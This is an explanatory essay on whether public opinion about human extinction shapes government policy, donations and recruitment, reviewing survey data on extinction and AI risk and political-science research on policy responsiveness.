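# Does Public Opinion About Existential Risk Matter for Policy, Funding and Recruitment?

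## Why ask whether the public's view of extinction matters?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, quote two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, and about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe caused by one. The second is much lower because a disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia, does not count as existential. Most surveys ask only about extinction.

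People who work on reducing existential risks disagree about whether the public's view of them matters. Some think it must in a democracy. Others think the work depends on a fairly small number of donors, researchers, activists and officials, and that what everyone else believes hardly matters.

A brief version of that argument took place in 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports this community, had surveyed 395 Americans about the chance of human extinction and posted the results as *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. The median estimate for the next century was 5%. The intern called the public's perception "highly important" for anyone trying to reduce the risk, arguing that understanding this perception might help explain why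 the issue gets so little attention and would be useful for building a movement and approaching decision-makers.

One commenter liked the study but did not find it obvious that the public's view of extinction risk matters. The commenter asked what would follow in practice if the public turned out to think the risk very high or very low. More concern might bring more recruits and donations, but the commenter expected these to depend much more on the share of people who consider the problem *very* important than on the opinion of the public as a whole. The commenter granted that the two are probably correlated to some extent, but still found the argument unconvincing. Someone else replied only that "Public opinion would likely matter for government funding in democracies," and nobody in the thread took the point further.

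The exchange raises three testable claims: that public opinion influences government policy and budgets, that it influences private donations, and that it brings recruits to the cause. The commenter doubted the claims about donations and recruits. The claim about governments appears in only one sentence, without evidence.

Behind the commenter's doubt is a point about who gets counted. An organisation that needs staff and money has little use for the average citizen's mild concern. It needs the few people who would change careers or give away a tenth of their income, and their number can grow or shrink while average opinion stays where it is. A survey question about probability doesn't reliably find these people either: in the intern's data, respondents who thought extinction likelier were only slightly more inclined to want the government to make preventing it a priority. An election works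 differently, since a voter who worries about extinction every day and a voter who thinks of it only when a pollster rings have one vote each. (The worried voter can also write letters, march and give money to candidates, so intensity counts for something in politics too.)

How much the commenter's concession matters depends on where donors and recruits come from. If they come from the population at large, a general rise in concern should produce roughly proportionally more of them. But public concern could double without producing more if they come mostly from a handful of universities, companies and social circles.

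### Why governments come into it

The reply about government funding rests on the assumption that governments should be paying. Economists' standard argument for this is that safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that it protects people whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one more person takes nothing away from the rest. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, described disaster risk reduction as a *global* public good. Each person does best by letting others pay for such goods, so voluntary contributions tend to fall short of what everybody would like spent. Taxes avoid this problem because nobody can opt out of them.

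Shulman and Thornley's figures for the United States give an idea of how strong the temptation is. They price a ten-year package of measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and research on AI safety, at under $400 billion. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. An American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, since the world population is below 9 billion, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

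Spread over 330 million Americans, this comes to about $1,960 worth of safety per person at a cost of about $1,210 each, which is a good collective purchase. But an American who paid her $1,210 alone would get less than a thousandth of a cent's worth of extra safety for herself, assuming that safety rises in proportion to spending. Almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is nearer the truth. On the cautious assumptions above, the package stops paying for itself if the real figure is below about 0.06 points, which is close to their 0.1, though less cautious assumptions would lower that threshold. Countries are also tempted to let others pay.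 A $1 trillion measure with the same 0.1-point effect would cost the United States more than Americans would gain from it, but a group of countries that split the cost could gain more than they spent.

Reducing existential risk may also require more money than private donors can provide. The Biden administration's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years to reduce biological risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI would be justified in most of the scenarios he models, even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing. For an economy of roughly $30 trillion, like that of the United States, 1% is $300 billion a year, which is more than private donors can sustain for a single cause. Governments can spend that much, at least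 in an emergency. Jones estimates that the United States in effect "spent" about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But that cost took the form of lost economic activity, and the country bore it when the pandemic was already under way, so it is weaker evidence of what a democracy will pay beforehand.

None of this arithmetic depends on what the public thinks about extinction. The estimates of risk come from people like Ord. Ordinary citizens contribute only the value of a life, which American agencies infer mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. A roofer's wages are evidence of how much he would pay to be a little safer, but not of whether he expects a nuclear war. But passing a cost-benefit test is evidently not enough to get a measure funded, since Shulman and Thornley also hold that the United States is seriously underspending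 on such measures by its own usual standards.

Shulman and Thornley treat public opinion as a limit on what governments can do. If a government acted on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, it would have reason to raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and build self-sufficient underground colonies, all for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that most citizens would withdraw their support and the policy would not last. But the limit can change. If advocates persuade people to care more about the distant future, people may become willing to pay for things that do little for anyone now alive, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild. On this view, governments should then fund them. This is mostly an argument about what governments ought to do, not about whether they actually do it when opinion shifts.

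### From a belief to a decision

Public concern about extinction may never lead to a law or funding, because several things have to happen first. People have to hold a view, give it some weight against everything else they care about, and express it through a vote, a letter or a protest. An official then has to notice, and needs both a reason to act and the power to do so.

Many people have no view on human extinction until somebody asks them for one, so there may be no public opinion to influence policy, funding or recruitment. One commenter under the intern's post linked to the claim that there is no such thing as public opinion. The answers also depend on whom the researcher asks. The general public is the adult population of a country, and learning its views requires a representative sample. The Center for the Governance of AI ran a nationally representative American survey on AI in June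 2018, with 2,000 respondents recruited through the polling firm YouGov. The intern's respondents, a month later, came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and more than half of them had a degree, so their answers are only a rough guide to what Americans think.

An issue's *salience* is the weight people give it when they think and vote. AI has low salience for a man who tells a pollster that it could end humanity but votes based on petrol prices. Another of the intern's commenters pointed out that respondents might also have wanted the government to do more about education or healthcare if asked, and that people want far more things "prioritized" than a government can manage. The intern's question did not make respondents choose. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a later set of five studies with 2,147 participants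 in the United States and China, did ask how extinction compares with other societal issues, and participants considered preventing it a priority. This result is harder to dismiss, although participants didn't have to give anything up to call something a priority in a questionnaire.

Some researchers try to measure salience more closely by not naming the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. An answer that mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as awareness of the risk from AI, but "technology" is too vague to count. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that took up the same approach in 2024, points out that open questions favour threats already on people's minds and prevent respondents from picking a danger they had never heard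 of from a list. Open questions are an improvement, but people can list AI first even if they rarely think about it and it doesn't matter much to them.

Expressing a view is also difficult. A vote covers every issue at once, so a candidate who wins or loses can seldom tell which issue decided the result. Survey answers are more specific, but they can still be ambiguous. One idea that came up in interviews the intern conducted was that preventing extinction might deserve to be a strategic priority but not to receive a large share of the budget. An official who reads that people want "more priority" for the problem therefore does not learn whether they would pay for it.

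If she does take notice, she might act because she fears for her seat, because she agrees, or because acting is easy and popular. If she expects no voter to punish her for doing nothing, she has little to gain from preventing a disaster that will probably not happen in her term. Her power to act depends heavily on the measure. Congress can fund prototype vaccines without asking any other country. Taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert is mostly up to the president. Restarting the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ord recommends, requires Russia's agreement, and American voters have no leverage over the Russian government, however worried they are.

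Policy can match public opinion without being caused by it. Political scientists speak of *congruence* when policy agrees with majority opinion, whatever the cause, and of *responsiveness* when a change in opinion causes a change in policy. If most people in a country approve of telescopes that look for dangerous asteroids, and the government pays for them, policy and opinion are congruent. But the government was not responding to the public if it built the telescopes because a few astronomers asked, and would have done so had nobody else cared. It would be responsive if it doubled the budget because public worry rose. The causation can also go the other way, when a minister makes speeches about asteroids and the public comes to share her concern. A single poll set beside a single budget looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, one needs to know what changed first, and preferably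 what happened in places where opinion did not change.

Public concern can lead to donations and recruitment in fewer steps than to policy change. Someone who reads about engineered pandemics and has money to spare can donate without an official's agreement. Someone who wants to work on the problem needs the skills and a job opening or grant, but does not need majority support.

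## What does the public believe about human extinction, and how firmly?

Across surveys of the public, most respondents think human extinction would be bad, give it a small but far from negligible chance of happening within a century, and want governments to do more to prevent it. Most also rank prevention below healthcare and schools when they have to choose. The figures vary a great deal with the wording of the question, which limits what politicians or campaigners can conclude from them.

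*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* asked 395 respondents for the percentage chance that humans will go extinct. The median answers were 1% for the next fifty years, 5% for the next hundred and 20% for the next five hundred. The means were higher, at 8%, 16% and 29%, because a minority gave very large numbers. For the next hundred years, 13% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, though the most common answer was zero. Respondents also rated how much priority the government gives to preventing extinction, and how much it should give, on a scale from 0 (no resources) to 10 (its number one priority). The median ratings were 2.5 and 6.2. The correlation between perceived risk and desired priority was only about 0.18, so differences in perceived risk account for roughly 3% of the variation in how much priority people wanted.

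In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin found the same median of 5% in two later American samples, one of 185 people in July 2022 and another of 251 in March 2024. Their 143 Chinese participants gave a median of 15%, though the difference from the Americans was not statistically significant. For comparison, the paper cites a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median was 6%. If these answers reflect what people believe, ignorance of the danger can't explain why the subject gets so little public attention. In the 2022 sample, 92% also said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The 2024 sample rated governments as the most able to reduce it (5.8 on a seven-point scale) and individual citizens as the least able (3.0).

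### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans surveyed called extinction bad when the only alternative was "not bad". When Coleman and colleagues also offered "neither good nor bad", 21% to 27% of participants chose it, depending on the sample, and 66% to 70% chose "bad".

Schubert and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people find extinction much worse than a disaster that humanity could survive. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. They then say whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who mainly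 counts the dead will pick the first difference, while someone who mainly cares about the loss of every future generation will pick the second, as Parfit did.

Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of a British sample and 19% of an American one agreed with Parfit. But the answers changed easily. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when the researchers added a few sentences pointing out that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave none. When they described that future as free of war and crime and much happier than today, the shares rose to 77% and 67%. Many people had apparently not been thinking about the long term until prompted. Of 28 people who already regarded existential risk as the most important cause, 24 agreed with Parfit without any prompting.

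This matters less for most policies than it might seem. Better vaccines or fewer missiles make both kinds of catastrophe less likely, so a voter who cares only about the deaths still has reason to want them. It matters more for the refuges that Shulman and Thornley discuss, because their benefits would go almost entirely to future generations.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman and colleagues tried to find out why people who put the risk at 5% don't treat it as the top priority. They asked participants how likely extinction would need to be this century for it to be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median American answer was 30%, and the median Chinese answer was 40%. Of the Americans, 71% named a threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

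Two experiments cast doubt on the apparent implication that the public would put extinction first if it came to believe that the risk was six times higher. In one, half of a sample of 1,000 Americans first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to deserve the highest priority, then answered the same question about the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered their median threshold for the world to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. It also raised the share of people whose own estimate of the risk reached their threshold from about 25% to 37%. All the participants then chose how to divide limited resources between extinction risks and five ordinary concerns, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the ordinary concern) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction risks). Those who had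 thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54, a difference small enough to be chance.

The other experiment assigned 568 people to either no training or 10 to 15 minutes of instruction in expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. One exercise concerned a volcano that probably won't erupt but is dangerous enough to justify preparing for. Most trainees learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right, but their thresholds and priorities were the same as the control group's. Only their estimate of the risk changed, and it fell from a median of 12% to 5%, the opposite of what an advocate using the training to win support would have hoped for.

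Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Their results do show that these two arguments failed, but "fixed" seems too strong, because average priorities differed between the two experiments for some other reason. The control groups answered nearly the same question about resources on the same scale. The January 2023 group averaged 0.54, leaning slightly towards extinction risks, and the March group averaged −0.68, leaning towards the ordinary concerns. That gap of more than a point is far larger than any effect the experiments produced, and Coleman and colleagues don't comment on it. The order of the questions may have caused it, or differences in who signed up.

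Answers also vary with the question format. Schubert and colleagues found that Americans rated funding work against extinction as somewhat more important than funding education, health care and social security (5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important). But when Coleman's 2024 sample had to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, just behind law and order and ahead of transport and car crashes.

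The 2022 survey of 185 Americans could produce very different headlines depending on which wording a newspaper quoted. Asked whether reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 62.7% (about 116 people) agreed. But 71.4% of the same sample (about 132 people) said that extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve "the very highest priority". A newspaper could therefore report either that almost two thirds of Americans want extinction prevention to come first or that seven in ten don't think extinction is likely enough to come first. The two groups add up to 248 people, so at least 63 of the 185 participants, about a third, must have given both answers.

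Either headline would be accurate. The first question doesn't ask people to weigh extinction against anything else, while asking for a threshold encourages them to set a high bar. The median respondent in the same sample thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, far above the 1% of GDP that Jones uses as his benchmark for AI. Few respondents are likely to have worked out what spending 11% would mean for their own taxes.

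### Do people have an opinion to report?

Political scientists use the term *non-attitudes* for survey answers that people make up on the spot because they have no settled view. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who in the 1960s studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, in no particular direction, and Converse concluded that a large part of the public had been answering more or less at random. In the 1990s, John Zaller argued that most people hold many half-formed and partly conflicting considerations about an issue, and answer from whichever come to mind. On this view, the answers do mean something, but they depend on what the interviewer has just made people think about.

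Zaller's account fits the extinction surveys fairly well. It would explain why a few sentences about the future doubled the share of British people who found extinction uniquely bad. It would also explain a detail in the training experiment. Its control group put the chance of extinction this century at 12%, more than twice the usual 5%, after reading a question that listed nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples. (The samples differed too, so the list may not be the whole reason.)

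The intern suspected that people had no firm views and tested this by asking how confident they were. To the intern's surprise, the median confidence in the hundred-year estimate was 65 out of 100, and the most common answer was 100. Yet 49 of the 395 respondents volunteered at the end that they rarely or never think about extinction. To reconcile these results, one commenter suggested that people who feel sure extinction is very unlikely type 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, then report high confidence. They are confident that extinction is very unlikely rather than in the 1% figure, which they might also have typed if the experts they trust had said one in a million.

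Earlier results support the commenter's point. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that Spencer Greenberg, who ran several such surveys on Mechanical Turk in 2017, asked two samples of more than 200 people each an identically worded question about the next fifty years. The median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, 100,000 times lower. Greenberg's respondents picked from eighteen options, six below 1%. Randle and Eckersley, who surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in 2013, offered no option below 1% and described two chances in ten as a "slight possibility". In their survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with the intern's 13%.

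Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a nearly identical question in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on the subject are an extreme case, but Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar website where Coleman's American participants signed up, also rely on volunteers. Pollsters can correct for some of this. Rethink Priorities, which also recruits on Prolific, estimates how opinions vary with traits such as age, education and party, then weights the results to match the make-up of the American population. This works for traits that the census or election returns record,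 but it can't do much if participants are unusually interested in surveys about human extinction.

The 5% probably means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" rather than a precise estimate. The same figure appears in 2018, 2022 and 2024, which is evidence of a stable public mood. Individual views may be less stable, but these surveys can't show that because none of them questioned the same people again later.

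### Opinion on AI since 2023

Answers to polls about AI also depend on wording. In the spring of 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time frame, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. That April, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how likely this was within specific periods, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within fifty years and 9% within ten. Of these respondents, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and 72% said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects.

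In a second poll, conducted in June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. A journalist could report any of these as what Americans think. The median is also hard to reconcile with Coleman's result nine months later, when the median American gave extinction from *all* causes, which include AI, a 5% chance. The samples weren't identical, but naming a vivid cause probably makes extinction easier to imagine and so raises the estimate.

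Far fewer people name AI as an extinction threat when a survey doesn't list it. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction within a century. Climate change appeared on 58% of the lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on 42%, pandemics on 37%, asteroids and other cosmic events on 25%, and AI on 9%. When YouGov showed British people a list of threats the year before, 17% ticked AI. Climate change was named more often without a list, probably because people filled all three blanks but ticked only about two boxes. The drop for AI is more striking because it happened even though people gave more answers. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when it is mentioned, or that they think of it but are afraid of looking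 silly.

By September 2026 the risk of AI causing human extinction was front-page news in the United States. A researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development. In the middle of that month, Politico and the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought that AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, but it describes the 17% as almost certain that AI *could* wipe us out. The two articles therefore attribute different beliefs to the same respondents, because someone can be sure that AI could destroy humanity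 without expecting that it will.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. More people feared humans using AI to do harm (52%) than autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Before alarm peaked in the summer, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely.

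It is tempting to set these figures beside those of 2023 and read off a trend. The closest pairs look like this:

| Americans who | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| are very or somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity | YouGov: 46% | Quinnipiac University: 73% |
| think extinction from AI likely | YouGov: 44% | Jain: 27% |
| expect AI to do more harm than good | Rethink Priorities: 31% | Quinnipiac University: 53% |
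| support a pause in AI development | Rethink Priorities: 51% | Politico: 48% |

Concern seems to have risen by more than half while belief in the danger fell by more than a third. These trends can't both simply reflect the same change in opinion. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to be concerned about. Jain's figure is for registered voters and YouGov's is for all adults. The 2023 pause covered only some kinds of AI research. Early in 2023, Monmouth University found 41% expecting more harm than good, ten points above Rethink Priorities' figure, so even the starting point is uncertain.

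Pollsters who repeat their own question give better evidence, and most of them report smaller changes. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life had barely changed by March 2026, before the summer's incidents. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change about the size of the poll's margin of error. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that when voters were asked for their reaction to AI in their own words, the share calling it dangerous or saying they were afraid fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%. Only 1% mentioned fears from science fiction. The main sign of a large change comes from the Existential Risk Observatory's open question, where the share of Americans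 naming AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from about 7% in an earlier survey to 24%. Because these people named AI without being prompted, this is more persuasive than the jump from 46% to 73%. Probably more Americans have now heard of the danger and can bring it to mind, while the number who feel it strongly has grown less.

### What people want done, and how much they want it

Opinion on what to do about AI has been steadier. In April 2023, 70% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% disagreed. In September 2026, 86% told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9% disagreed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The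 Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October Associated Press-NORC survey in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The percentages differ because the questions do, but more people favoured caution than opposed it in every poll. An official can rely on that, at least in the United States, the only country these 2026 polls cover.

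How much caution people want is far less clear. When the Politico poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. Some of those who chose a pause in the Politico poll would presumably have chosen to slow down if they had had that option. Supporters of a moratorium could cite the 48% as fairly as opponents could cite the 30%.

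People could answer all of these questions without giving up anything they would notice. About eight in ten adults in the October survey called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. When Jain's poll asked voters for their two most important issues, 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it, and only about 2% both thought so and named it. The other 4% who named AI did not think it was likely to cause extinction, so they must have chosen it for other reasons.

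## When do democratic governments do what the public wants?

American government policy agrees with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. When opinion on an issue shifts, policy moves in the same direction about as often. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page accept both figures from earlier research but argue that ordinary people have little or no influence on policy. If they are right, persuading the average American to worry about extinction would barely change federal policy.

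### Counting matches

In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro looked for issues on which American public opinion had shifted, then checked whether policy moved the same way. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion two-thirds of the time. That is better than coincidence, though not overwhelmingly so, because policy that changes can only move towards the public or away from it, and chance alone would produce agreement about half the time.

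Policy matched public opinion more closely when the shift in opinion was large, lasting or on a salient issue, according to Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, an archived set of graduate students' notes. Page and Shapiro counted an issue as more salient when fewer people answered "don't know". This is a weak measure of salience, because people can give a definite answer on an issue that doesn't affect how they vote.

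Checking whether opinion or policy changed first rules out the explanation that people come to like whatever the government has already done. It doesn't rule out that a president won people over before acting, and Page and Shapiro themselves argued a few years later that presidents can change public opinion.

A 2003 review of the research concluded that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy. The effect was larger on more salient issues and remained strong when researchers took account of interest groups, parties and elites. The review also found that these conclusions could be generalised only to a limited extent.

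One reason for caution is that most researchers choose issues from polls, because without a poll they have no opinion to compare with the policy. In *Democracy's Denominator*, Jason Barabas started instead from hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and related them to whatever polling existed. Across this wider range he found little or no relationship between what the public wanted and what the government did.

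A made-up example shows why it matters which issues a study starts from. Suppose a government decides 100 matters in a year. Pollsters ask about the 20 that are in the news, and the government sides with the majority on 13 of them, or 65%. If its decisions on the other 80 are unrelated to public opinion, about 40 will match the majority view by chance. The government then agrees with the majority on about 53% of all its decisions, well below the 65% found for the polled issues. Much of the work on existential risk probably falls among the 80, since few pollsters ask about safety rules for virus laboratories or wastewater monitoring.

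Starting from polls can also make a government look less responsive than it is, because pollsters ask about popular ideas that no legislator has taken up. Barabas's oddest result, which sampling doesn't explain, is that policy tended to go against public opinion on highly salient issues that attracted media attention. The 2003 review would lead one to expect the opposite. Perhaps some issues stay in the news because the public wants a change and Congress is deadlocked over it.

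### Do ordinary people have any influence of their own?

Gilens and Page used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with a median income and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change happened within four years.

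On its own, the average citizen's opinion predicted policy, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included the views of the affluent and of interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The chance that a policy change was adopted rose from about 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly against to strongly in favour. It stayed at around 30% whether a few average citizens wanted the change or nearly all of them did.

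This can be true even if average citizens usually get what they want. If a government always does what the rich prefer, and the average citizen agrees with the rich about 90 of 100 proposals, she gets her way 90 times, and anyone comparing her opinions with policy will find a close match. But if she changed her mind about half of those 90 and the rich didn't, the government would make the same decisions and she would get her way only 45 times. In such a country, a campaign against extinction risk could succeed by persuading everybody or only the rich, but not by persuading only average citizens.

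Real opinions overlap almost as much as they do in this example. In Gilens and Page's data, support among middle-income and affluent people had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after they corrected for survey error. When two things rise and fall together this closely, it is hard to separate their effects statistically. To test how misleading this could be, Bashir (2015) generated artificial data with the same correlations, set the average citizen's true influence himself, and checked whether Gilens and Page's approach could recover it. When he set the true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was practically zero in more than 20% of the trials. The problem went away when he made the two groups' opinions less alike.

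Bashir's simulation doesn't show that average citizens have influence. By his own calculation, Gilens and Page's main result is still about two and a half times as likely if the true coefficient is 0.03 as if it is 0.41. Someone who started out thinking that these were the only two possibilities and that they were equally likely should now put about 71% on 0.03. That is some evidence for Gilens and Page, but it is too weak to support their statement that the data "decisively" reject the view that the average voter is in charge.

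Bashir also found that policy changed 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured the change, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the affluent did. When the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. Alexander Branham's early doubts about the "oligarchy" finding appeared in Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. He, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later found that policy responded similarly to different income groups. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Who Gets Represented?* describes earlier work by Wlezien and Soroka as showing that politicians can be "surprisingly even-handed" between income groups.

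Equal scores don't prove equal influence, though. Bashir notes that when the groups disagreed, average citizens more often favored the status quo, and in American politics the status quo usually holds. They may therefore have gotten their way in some cases without influencing the outcome.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns argues that it matters less than it seems whether governments follow the rich or the middle class, because income groups can differ in how much they like various policies and still rank them in much the same order. Suppose 70% of the middle class want better vaccines, 50% want fewer missiles and 30% want underground refuges, and support among the rich is fifteen points lower for each. A government that listened only to the rich would still begin with the vaccines. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*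 that such coincidences are not enough, and Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the groups tend to agree about the policies people like most and least. They may not agree about AI regulation, where agreement is most needed, since Gilens and Page list corporate regulation, along with taxes and trade, among the subjects on which affluent and ordinary Americans disagree.

More recently, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has turned to Gilens's earlier work. Gilens had dealt with the overlap in opinions by keeping only proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Among these, policy seemed to follow the affluent and ignore the poor. Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when a researcher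 combines the parts. Some invented figures show how it can happen:

| Proposals | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular with the rich | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| More popular with the rich | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| More popular with the poor | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| More popular with the poor | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Within each kind of proposal, the government adopts more of those that the poor like better (45% against 35% in the first pair and 35% against 25% in the second). But the pattern disappears when one analysis includes all four rows. The government adopts an average of 35% of proposals whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. At the same levels of support among the rich, it adopts 25%, 35% and 45%.

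The table does not show whether this government responds to the poor or to the rich. The figures would be the same if it ignored the poor and its adoption rate were always ten percentage points plus half the level of support among the rich. They would also be the same if it responded only to the poor but, for some unrelated reason, adopted 20 percentage points more of the proposals popular with the rich. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show which income group has more influence, so his last test treats the public as a whole. It finds that policy reflects the public's preferences even after accounting for interest groups.

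*Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026) quotes Enns, who says he believes this "overturns" the claim that average citizens have little or no independent influence. That seems too strong, because the public as a whole includes the affluent. He has removed much of the reason to be confident in the claim but hasn't shown that it is false.

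We can't learn much about billionaires' influence from any of this research. An "affluent" household in Gilens and Page's study earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can now earn about that much. The owners of AI companies may have far more influence than either side has measured.

The finding about interest groups is firmer. Their positions had almost no correlation with the opinions of either income group (0.04 and 0.05), so the overlap that undermines the other estimates hardly affects this one. However, groups may prefer to back proposals that look likely to pass, which would exaggerate their influence. Interest groups often oppose change. When any groups took a position on a proposal, most of them opposed it in 55% of cases and supported it in 36%. Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership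 groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part. Individual groups of the two types were about equally influential. An association of citizens worried about AI might therefore have as much influence as the average trade association, but it would usually face more than one of them.

### How much difference popularity makes

Even very popular policy changes usually fail in the United States. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals with narrow majority support became policy about 30% of the time, and proposals with 80% support only about 43% of the time. A bill has to get through two chambers and past the president, so its opponents have many chances to stop it. If the pattern from 1981 to 2002 still holds, a proposal with 86% support, the level Quinnipiac University found for independent AI safety standards, has slightly less than an even chance of adoption within four years.

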